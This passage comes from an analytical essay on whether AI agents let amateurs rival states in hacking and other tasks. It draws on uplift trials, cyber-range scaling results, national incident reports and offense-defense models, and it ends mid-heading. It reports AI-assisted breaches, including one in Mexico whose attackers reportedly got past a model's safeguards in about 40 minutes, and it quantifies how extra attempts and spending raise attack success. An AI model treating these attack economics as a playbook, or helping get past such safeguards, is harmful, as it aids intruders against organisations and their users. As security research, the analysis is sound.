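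RAND did not repeat the trial with novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now get the same results, which seems right for these challenges. Each challenge came with a target and a goal, and none had defenders. A real attacker has to choose a target, recognise what is worth taking and avoid arrest, and the RAND studies don't test whether a model can supply the judgement needed to do those things.

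When an AI agent does the whole task, it is odd to measure "uplift", or how much AI improves a person's performance. The user contributes only a sentence of instructions and $20, and an expert who contributed the same would get the same result. Expertise matters only when the agent makes a mistake that an expert would notice. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), from the French research institute EURECOM, studied people trying to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Novices with AI understood the code as well as experts did, but checking the AI's answers still took knowledge of the field. AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because it reported so many that didn't exist.

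An agent on a range can rule out such false alarms by testing each supposed flaw. Testing them all on a well-guarded network could alert the owner, so expert judgement is likely to stay valuable longest against the targets that supporters of counterpower most want to reach.

### Work that needs hands

Most supporters have hacking in mind, but some also hope AI will let ordinary people do other things that once took an expert. One trial tested this for physical work in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, through 39 four-hour sessions (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their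 safety filters.

The five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do any of them. Each person worked alone and had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after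 the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. That makes sense, since a task like handling a pipette is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, and the novices had no way to recognize the mistakes.

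Novices did far better with AI on tasks they could do entirely at a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, lists one in which 57 novices answered biology questions 4.16 times as accurately with AI as without. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes such novices working at length with several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. These are from the same generation as the models in the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain why novices did better at the computer.

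Hacking is much more like computer-based biology than laboratory biology. Everything a target sends back is text or data that a model can read, and an attacker can practice on a copy of the target's software as often as she likes. But RAND's participants in 2025 also worked entirely at computers, and they mostly failed too. A few months later, an agent that could take over the novice's part of the work produced better results on the same challenges, whereas no agent in the laboratory biology trial could do the physical work.

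### Who gains most

AI could help everyone and either narrow or widen the gap between beginners and experts. In Etzioni's customer-support example, the beginners caught up. RAND's results for novices and technical people lean the same way. Aguirre and colleagues call this possible narrowing "skill-levelling".

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges, produced a much larger set of results. Hack The Box, which runs an online platform for practising hacking, held the contest. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 958 were all human and 120 used AI agents under human supervision. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the AI teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. Overall, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. Among the top 5% of teams it was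 only 1.69 times as high, and the best human team beat the best AI team.

On these figures, AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger teams. But SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest. Speed may partly explain the difference. The best AI teams finished challenges several times faster than the best human teams, although AI teams overall were slightly slower than human teams. So AI seems to have helped weaker teams solve more challenges and stronger teams solve them faster.

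The teams chose for themselves whether to compete with AI, and those that set up AI agents for a contest were probably keener than the average entrant. More than half of the human teams finished nothing, so some of the 3.2-fold advantage must come from comparing people who tried hard with people who barely tried. The teams in the top 5% had presumably all tried, so their figure of 1.69 is likely to be the better guide, although it too comes from a company that sells training.

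The AI teams had their largest advantage on challenges of medium difficulty, and there were three challenges that none of them solved. An unskilled person with an agent could therefore expect to reach a middling standard quite easily but get no further. These results predate Mythos Preview and both Astra models, so the limit has probably risen since then, for experts as well as unskilled people.

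### Who carried out the attacks

Real attacks show what someone managed to do with AI, but unlike experiments, they seldom reveal who it was or how much the person already knew.

The most striking case is a series of breaches in Mexico, reported by the security firm Gambit and described in *Big Tech sets AI to catch AI* (Mawson, 2026). According to Gambit, attackers broke into the Mexican tax authority and at least eight other organisations within a month, exposing 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. They used more than 1,000 prompts, got past the AI's safeguards in about 40 minutes and had a second AI platform analyse what they found. Gambit says the attacker was "a small group of individuals", not a state.

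Gambit sells protection against such attacks, so its numbers should be treated with some caution. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the 195 million records can't simply be one per resident. If the rest of the account is right, a few people carried out an attack on a government that one might have expected from an intelligence agency. This is good evidence that AI can make a small group dangerous, but weaker evidence about unskilled people, because a small group can be very good at hacking. Gambit describes the members as directing the AI like an operational team, and the more than 1,000 prompts suggest that the AI needed a lot of direction. The members could belong at RAND's second or third level, among professional hackers and criminal syndicates, as easily as at the first.

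Britain has more cases and even less information about the people behind them. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that the model can plan an attack, read the results and adjust. They disrupted some victims' services for a time and took over other victims' systems.

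Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that these programs, of which ARTEX is the best known, began as legitimate tools for companies testing their own defences. Attackers often combine them with open-weight models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers, so vetting by AI developers doesn't necessarily stop the attackers. The security firm Infrawatch has found such programs running on 8,105 machines, though some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

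The NCSC found that the attacks relied on old weaknesses such as leaked passwords, default passwords and badly configured systems. The programs didn't let attackers do anything an ordinary attacker couldn't already do, but they made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC had predicted that by 2027 AI would increase the number of attacks on systems that lacked the latest patches. That increase has happened, though many of the attackers haven't needed even a known software flaw. In the same assessment, the NCSC expected AI's most significant effect to come from finding and exploiting flaws. Models can now do this in tests, but the NCSC didn't see it in these incidents.

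AI agents help amateurs by making it easy to keep trying. One person with an agent can now make as many break-in attempts in a weekend as would once have taken twenty amateurs. But the agent doesn't improve her chances against a company that has changed all its default passwords.

The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 provides similar evidence. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as tricking an employee or misusing a valid account, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by hostile states such as Russia and China.

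None of these reports identifies an attacker as an amateur. The people known to be novices are the ones in the trials. The small group in Gambit's report is anonymous. The British government has not named whoever attacked its Department for Work and Pensions in November, and The Straits Times mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission without saying who was responsible. The July break-in at Hugging Face had no human attacker.

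Identifying attackers may not get easier as AI agents spread. Investigators could once infer something about an attacker's skill from the quality of the intrusion, but if beginners and professionals use the same agent, their intrusions may look much alike. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model continue from where a different model had left off in the same target, which saved time and money. An investigator who found such a break-in would have to separate the work of two attackers, and the second might have succeeded without skill by building on the first one's work.

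## What more money and computing power add

Companies and states can buy the same agents that let a novice complete an attack, and far more of them. Premise 2 therefore depends on how much each side gains. A relative gain is the factor by which someone's output grows, and an absolute gain is the amount added to it. In the earlier example, an amateur and an agency both improved fourfold, so their relative gains were equal, but the agency's absolute gain was a hundred times as large.

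Beginners may gain proportionally more than experts, as the NeuroGrid hacking contest suggested, but the absolute gap between them can still grow. Suppose that before AI the web designer found 2 software flaws a year and a security company found 300, or 150 times as many. If AI made her 20 times as productive and the company 10 times as productive, she would find 40 flaws and the company 3,000, only 75 times as many. But the company's lead would have grown from 298 flaws to 2,960. To bring it back to 298, she would have to become more than 1,350 times as productive as she was before AI.

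Beginners don't always gain more from AI than experienced people do. Daniotti and colleagues found that less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive (Utrecht University, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*). The research runs to the end of 2024, before agents such as Claude Code took over most of the steps at which novices go wrong, so the result may not hold for newer tools.

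The gap can close completely when there is a limit to what anyone can achieve, because extra money buys nothing beyond that limit. If a client's program contains only 15 flaws and the designer's model finds all 15, the security company can't find more, however many models it runs.

### Longer runs and more of them

A developer trains a model once, but somebody has to pay for computing power every time the model is run, which researchers call "inference". A user who wants better results from the same model can give one agent more tokens, so that it can notice a mistake and try another approach, or can start several agents on the task and keep the best result.

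AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how AI models' hacking ability changes when they can use more tokens. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could complete tasks that would take a skilled human about 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 20 times as many tokens (50 million), that rose to about 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

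*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI with the security firm Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

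A curve like this favours people with little money, because the first few doublings are cheap. Going from $10 to $20 adds as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. But elites can afford many more doublings. The largest budget on RAND's scale of attackers is a million times the smallest, or about 20 doublings. At 5.4 points each, 20 doublings would be more than enough to turn near-certain failure into near-certain success.

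Nobody has published a test of whether the curve continues that far. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and all cost less than $60, so an amateur could have afforded all the improvement that AISI measured. A billion tokens would cost about $850 at the rate AISI paid for Anthropic's Opus models. The tests are therefore good evidence of what spending up to about a thousand dollars adds, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of spending a million more.

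McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that all ten models tested on AISI's narrow hacking tasks were still improving at a budget of 50 million tokens. But on The Last Ones, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million, at a high but imperfect average. AISI had expected the earlier version to keep improving beyond that point.

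Outside hacking, extra computing power sometimes barely improves results. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget for a set of difficult medical questions from 16,000 to 10 million, and the score rose by 0.3 points. AISI thinks longer runs help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. Hacking is therefore one of the fields where spending more money is most likely to improve results.

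### Fifty attempts

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 5%, that chance is 5% for one attempt, about 40% for ten, and about 92% for fifty. A person who can pay for fifty attempts can therefore get at least one success fairly reliably, even from an agent that usually fails.

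The next table shows how many independent attempts are needed for a 95% chance of success. It also compares their total cost with the budgets on RAND's scale, assuming $10 per attempt, the average cost of AISI's runs.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed | Total cost | Lowest RAND level that could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | $20 | Amateur |
| 5% | 59 | $590 | Amateur |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 | Crime syndicate |
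| 0.001% | About 300,000 | About $3 million | Leading state-backed institution |

Money makes the most difference in the two lower rows, where success is possible but rare. In the top row, a state has hardly any advantage over the web designer. More money would also hardly improve the odds against AISI's Zero Energy network, which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into on every run at a median cost of $168, though a million dollars could pay for attacks on thousands of such networks.

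The formula exaggerates the value of money when attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose a target has a 10% chance of having a flaw the model can exploit, and each attempt succeeds half the time if the flaw exists. A single attempt still has a 5% chance of success. But fifty attempts have only a 10% chance, rather than the 92% the formula gives, because 90% of the time the target has no such flaw.

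Results on AISI's ranges look more like this second case. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, where the newer models succeeded. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Fifty more runs of GLM-5.2 would probably stall in much the same place, whereas a better model might get through on the first try. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that splitting a budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent had to work in a persistent environment, as a hacker does.

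A real target also changes between attempts. The first failed break-in may alert the owner, who then closes the route the other 49 attempts would have used. An attacker can avoid this only by trying a different organisation each time.

### Rising costs and falling prices

If better results require more inference, people with more money will get better AI from the same model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, draws this conclusion from the shift towards models that reason at length before they answer. By then, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the versions that used the most inference. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. He thinks rich and poor people briefly had equally good AI too, but no longer do.

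Ord expects open-weight models to matter somewhat less for the same reason, since people who get the weights for free must still pay for the computing power to run them. But he makes an exception for someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain a dangerous weapon. A small group could spend its whole budget on one such task and get results it couldn't afford every day.

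In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applies a similar idea to attack and defence. Security software has traditionally cost little to run, so a company could use it on every machine. Withers worries that the best AI tools will cost too much for that. A defender would have to examine everything an attacker might reach, while the attacker could spend the same money on a few promising places.

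Suppose a hospital group has 20,000 systems, and a thorough examination by the best model costs $100 per system. The group would have to pay $2 million each time a better model appeared, while an attacker could examine ten systems for $1,000. If the price rose to $10,000 per system, the group would have to pay $200 million and the attacker $100,000, which is far more than an amateur has. Rising costs therefore support premise 3, because they leave defenders exposed, but weaken premise 2, because only richer attackers can take advantage. Withers expects the problem to matter most with well-resourced attackers. He also thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far, and says he gives the opposite possibility more space because it would be so serious.

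Withers's argument depends on extra spending continuing to improve attacks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacking and defending agents at fixed levels of cost, gives this assumption some support. It found that agents did better on attack challenges when they had more computing power, and that spending affected attack and defence tasks differently.

People disagree about whether the best AI is becoming more expensive. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divided the cost of an AI's work by the hours a human would need to do the same work. In the data he used, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute programming tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which matched his figure for a human engineer. The total cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, or about 25 times, while the tasks became less than three times as long. Ord called his evidence "moderate"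 and suspected that the OpenAI prices in the data were too high.

A reply on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that costs had not risen relative to human labour from one leading model to the next. Even when spending was capped at 1/32 of what a human would cost, the length of task that AI could do doubled about every three months. Another critic of Ord's work on inference, writing on Epoch AI's site, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Withers estimates that it falls by a factor of ten or more each year. At a tenfold fall each year, a $10,000 attack would cost $1,000 after one year and $100 after two.

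The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary people's own progress. A task that only a crime syndicate can afford today will probably be within an amateur's budget in a year or two, though by then the syndicate will be spending its $10,000 on something harder.

### Thirty thousand agents

AI developers have two advantages that customers can't buy. They use their models before anyone else, and they own or rent enough computing power to run many copies at once. Anthropic has said it runs about 30,000 agents at a time.

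GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost an outside customer about $330,000 an hour. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic's agents do other work and the company doesn't pay retail prices, but no household or campaign group could afford to run anything similar for even a morning.

How much such a fleet achieves depends on the task. If each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, 30,000 independent attempts have a 26% chance of at least one success. A fleet can also examine 30,000 separate programs at once, so it is very well suited to searching for vulnerabilities. It helps much less when each step of a job can't start until the previous one is finished.

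A developer also has to choose between running many agents and letting each one think for longer. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. A developer running 30,000 copies could then run only 300. The developer would still be far ahead of any household, since the household's one agent would also need 100 times the computing power.

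Early access makes these numbers more important. For weeks or months before release, a developer can run thousands of copies of a model better than any available to the public. Outsiders can't make up for this by buying more attempts with an older model that lacks the skill the task requires.

### One engineer and half a million lines

To show what one person can now do, supporters of wide access can point to an engineer who supervised AI as it ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program in another programming language or for another kind of system. The pace was almost 49,000 lines a day, more than anyone could write or even read carefully in that time.

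This is evidence that one person can direct an amount of labour that used to take a team. But the engineer used a pre-release model, which an equally skilled outsider could not have used at the time. The headline numbers therefore reflect both the individual's power and access that somebody else granted, and they don't show how much each contributed.

Porting is also unusually well suited to AI. The old program already does what the new one should do, so an agent can run both and compare the results. An engineer who wanted an original program of half a million lines would have to decide what all of it should do.

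A better test of individual power would be whether an outsider could repeat the feat once the model went on sale. Work on a similar problem suggests that smaller versions would be affordable. In MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks. At the Opus rate, a billion tokens would cost $850, the same as the earlier run. So insiders' advantage is probably temporary, at least over people who know enough to supervise the work.

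### More code, few more users

Producing more doesn't necessarily achieve more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using records of which developers used AI tools, they compared those who adopted each tool with similar developers around the time of adoption.

Mert Demirer and colleagues counted "commits", the sets of changes that developers save to a project. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code, raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Demirer told MIT Sloan, his business school, that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the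 finished versions offered to users, by 30%. On four large app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

They attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists often represent such a relationship with a formula in which output depends on AI effort *A* and human effort *H*. With an elasticity of 0.25, and with equal weights chosen here for illustration, it is:

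output = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (*A*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling only AI effort raises it by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26%, because the human part of the work limits it.

This limits elites too. An agency with thousands of AI agents but too few people to judge their findings may gain little from adding another thousand. But the agency can hire more people, while the web designer has only her own working day. If human effort is the scarce part, organizations with large payrolls will keep their advantage even after good models become cheap.

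The figures come from ordinary software development, and hacking may need less human effort, as the fully automatic runs on AISI's ranges suggest. But most uses of a successful hack still take human effort. A group that copied a ministry's files would have to work out which ones mattered and persuade somebody to read them. The app marketplaces suggest that finding readers would be hard, since more apps did not lead people to spend more time using them.

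### When every side adopts

In many contests, a person's success depends on what opponents do with the same tools. Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe several such arms races in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*. Academic journals receive large numbers of AI-written papers and use AI to help review them. Brazil's courts adopted AI to sort cases, then received more cases because people were using AI to file them.

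Lobbying offers the best example of an individual keeping up with an industry. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public to comment on internet regulation. Broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments against it, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions of fake comments in favour. Both used software that was primitive by today's standards. The student nearly matched the companies' volume, but a regulator has little reason to take the number of comments seriously when each side has faked millions.

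AI can do more for people who have something specific to tell a regulator. Agencies can easily dismiss general complaints, and most people lack the time to learn the details that would make a comment useful. AI helps them with those details at little cost. By one estimate from 2025, people were already using it for a fifth of public submissions to the American consumer-finance regulator. But as submissions grow longer and more numerous, agencies turn to AI to read them, and officials may never see a citizen's well-argued letter. Schneier and Sanders expect any side's advantage to be temporary.

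They think the companies that sell AI gain whichever side is ahead. A tenant and a landlord who both use AI to argue about an eviction are paying the same few firms, and neither can safely stop while the other continues. Open-weight models weaken this argument a little, because the tenant can run one without paying its developer, but somebody still profits from the chips. The tenant may also be better off than before, even if the landlord has the better model, because a competent reply to an eviction notice is worth much more than no reply.

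Rules affect who gains from AI. A landlord who owns 5,000 flats can use it to start proceedings against every tenant who pays late, while each tenant has only one case to defend. In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) suggest that courts could charge a party higher filing fees as it files more suits, and they want more money for public defenders. Rising fees would cost the landlord far more than a tenant who files one suit, which would remove some of the advantage of scale. Cheaper AI alone would not do that.

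### Good enough for what?

Believers in counterpower can accept everything above and reply that small groups need only enough capability for their own aims, not parity. For example, a residents' association that suspects its landlord of overcharging needs only one agent that can add up the bills correctly, and the correct total is the same even if the landlord has a thousand agents.

This reply is strong when success depends only on completing a task, not on outperforming others. Attacking the network in The Last Ones takes at least 30 million tokens, which would cost about $26 at Opus prices. Once a cheap enough model can complete such an attack, a group that wants to break into a similar network doesn't need a state's budget, even if the state could break into a hundred better networks on the same day.

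The reply is weaker when an opponent sets the standard. If the landlord disputes the association's sum in court, the association needs a better case than the landlord's lawyers can make with their own AI. An owner who pays to have a network searched for flaws makes it harder to break into, and can pay for another search after each new model appears. If a group has to break into that particular network, what counts as "good enough" depends on how much the owner spends.

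## Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Premise 3 is that elites will be unable to protect what they value. Better AI helps an attacker find ways into a ministry's computers, but the ministry can also use AI to repair flaws and spot intruders. Security scholars compare the two sides using the offence-defence balance, which is roughly what an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender must spend to stop the attack.

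Scholars lean towards thinking that hacking favours attackers but have reached no consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). One can ask which way AI will move the balance without settling that dispute.

### Whose costs, and for what

Suppose breaking into a clinic's appointment system costs $2,000 and preventing the break-in costs $10,000. The ratio of costs favours the attacker by five to one. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, thinks a useful measure must also include what each side stands to gain. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), she compares the value of an attack minus its cost with the value of the defence minus its cost. She calls the balance "dyadic", meaning it holds for a particular pair of opponents and not for hacking in general.

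Her main example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plant. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. That gave the defence a cost advantage of very roughly ten to one. But both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at something like $10 billion a year, so the expense probably mattered little to either.

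The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme was expensive because its planners needed to know how the plant's machinery worked. Engineers keep much of that knowledge in their heads, so hackers can't copy it. Slayton's Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, puts the delay the attack caused at less than three months. She thinks attackers seem to have an advantage mainly because their goals tend to be simpler and defenders manage their systems badly. A small group might therefore have the advantage over a water company if it wanted to steal customer records, but be at a disadvantage if it wanted to wreck a particular pump.

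Slayton doubted that anyone could calculate an attack's chance of success in advance. Successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of an attack's cost. In 2015 she asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a breach usually took. He replied that the staff didn't count them, because counting would distract the attackers, and that the exercises were too artificial to provide good data. An AI agent's attempts can now be counted because everything it tries is logged, but cyber ranges are still artificial.

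### One way in, many chances of discovery

People often argue that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation, similarly argues that an attacker needs one exploitable vulnerability, while the defender has to secure every system and entry point.

An attacker generally needs to succeed only once to break in, but breaking in is usually just the first step. Someone who wants a ministry's files must then find them, gain permission to open them and copy them out before the ministry notices and responds. The ministry can prevent the theft by detecting and stopping the intruder at any of these steps.

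Suppose a network has 100 possible entrances, and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit. An attacker who checks them all has an 87% chance of finding at least one. Suppose the rest of the attack takes 32 steps, the length of the attack on AISI's range The Last Ones, and the defenders have the same chance *q* of noticing each step. The chance that they miss every step is (1 − *q*)^32.

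| Chance that defenders notice a given step | Chance that they miss all 32 steps | Chance of getting in and finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 63% |
| 5% | 19% | 17% |
| 10% | 3% | 3% |

Defenders who notice only a tenth of an intruder's actions will almost always discover her, even if they left her an easy way in. AI could move a company up or down this table by helping the intruder behave like an ordinary employee, or by helping the defenders notice when she behaves differently from one.

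The steps aren't really independent, since a team that lacks the software to see one step may be unable to see the next ten. Detecting an attack also helps only if somebody acts in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy network took a little over five hours, so if a similar attack triggered an alert on Saturday and nobody read it until Monday, it would be too late to stop the attack. Some attackers don't need to hide. A person who wants to knock a website offline for a morning expects the owner to notice. The old saying is most accurate for short, noisy attacks like that one.

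### When both sides search harder

People often express the balance between attackers and defenders as a fixed ratio. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat an opponent that spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, and $6 million should defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, question whether the ratio stays the same as both sides spend more. This matters for AI because a better model can make everyone's search for software flaws more productive at once.

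In their model, a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker looks for *A* of them and the defender for *D*, and neither can find more than *N*. Each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is:

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The number of flaws that only the attacker knows about can be estimated by multiplying the number it finds by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 to itself. If each finds 50, it can expect 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

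The same model gives the number of flaws an attacker must find to expect one that the defender has missed. When the defender has found 50 of the 100 flaws, the attacker needs to find 2. When the defender has found 90, the attacker needs 10, and when the defender has found 99, the attacker needs all 100. The defender's last few discoveries therefore hinder the attacker far more than its first few. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the particular flaws that defenders find, so fixing those flaws does little to hinder attackers. His argument holds in their model when both sides have found few flaws.

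A country that builds a wall along half its border gets little protection, because an invader can go round the end. France's Maginot Line had this weakness in 1940. A complete wall costs about twice as much as half a wall but is much more than twice as useful.

Defenders gain the later advantage only if they can close every gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, since interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if there were too many. If both sides fired twice as many missiles, about twice as many would hit the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that a large enough swarm of defensive drones could block every approach to a target. The commenter who wanted cheap weapons for the masses may therefore have been too quick to concede that drone swarms can stop other drone swarms.

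### An illustration with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe let each side find flaws at a steady rate until none are left. In practice the last flaws are probably the hardest to find. The following formula is a simplified illustration, not their model. It assumes that each extra unit of effort finds the same fraction of the flaws that remain. If both sides put in effort *x*, the expected number of flaws known to the attacker but not to the defender is:

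*N*(1 − e^(−*ax*))e^(−*dx*)

Here *a* is the productivity of the attacker's effort and *d* is the productivity of the defender's. When *a* is 1, an attacker finds about 63% of the flaws with one unit of effort. The next table assumes 100 flaws and *a* = 1.

| Effort on each side (*x*) | Equally productive defender (*d* = 1) | Defender ten times as productive (*d* = 10) | Defender a tenth as productive (*d* = 0.1) |
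|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.69 | 25 | 0.05 | 47 |
| 3 | 4.7 | Almost none | 70 |

Against an equally productive defender, the attacker has the most flaws to itself at an effort of about 0.69, when each side has found half of them. Against the defender who is ten times as productive, the attacker never has more than 3.5 flaws to itself. Against the weak defender, that number rises until the effort reaches 2.4, and it is still 37 at an effort of 10. So an improvement in AI that doubles everybody's effort can help the defender at one organisation and the attacker at another at the same time.

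Even 4.7 flaws may be far too many, since an attacker may need only one. The chance that the attacker has at least one is still above 99% at an effort of 3, falling to about 49% at an effort of 5 and 9% at an effort of 7. An equally productive defender therefore has to increase effort well past the peak before finding flaws keeps a determined intruder out. Until then, the defender depends on detecting intruders once they are inside.

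### New code and slow patches

The illustration assumes that the program never changes, but developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws. Neither side has searched for these yet, so both are back at the stage where more searching helps the attacker. AI may make this worse by increasing the amount of new code, as it did for the GitHub developers whose commits rose by up to 180%.

But a developer can search new code before anyone else sees it. If the developer puts in three units of effort at a productivity of 1, only about 5 of every 100 flaws are left when the program goes on sale. Slayton's brief lists this head start among defenders' advantages, along with complete access to their own systems. A defender with both advantages could avoid most of the early period in which attackers gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders would keep the advantage only if they found flaws faster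 than developers introduced them.

The illustration also assumes that the defender's patches take effect immediately. If an owner installs only half of them, the attacker has about 50 usable flaws at an effort of 3, instead of 4.7. That number keeps rising towards 50 as both sides' effort grows. With equally productive sides, the later period in which the defence gains arrives only if the owner installs more than half the patches. Even then, the share of flaws that are usable can't fall below the share of patches left uninstalled.

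Publishing a patch can increase the risk to anyone who delays installing it, because attackers can use it to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

Finally, the illustration assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use the same AI model, they may well find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that this would favour the defender, since a flaw that both sides know about stops being useful to the attacker once the defender repairs it. Early access for vetted firms could also favour the defender. If next year's open-weight models find only the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in April 2026, defenders will have had a long time to deal with them.

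Nobody knows how many flaws a program has, so it is hard to tell how close defenders are to finding them all. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands in major software, but that could be most of them or a small fraction. Comparing two independent searches can give an estimate of the total. If one finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 10 are in both lists, there are probably about 300 (60 × 50 ÷ 10), of which 200 remain unfound. But if both searches used the same model, the overlap would be larger and the program would look safer than it is. In Irregular's test, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest zero-day challenges, which suggests that current models still miss many flaws.

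### A weekend at Hugging Face

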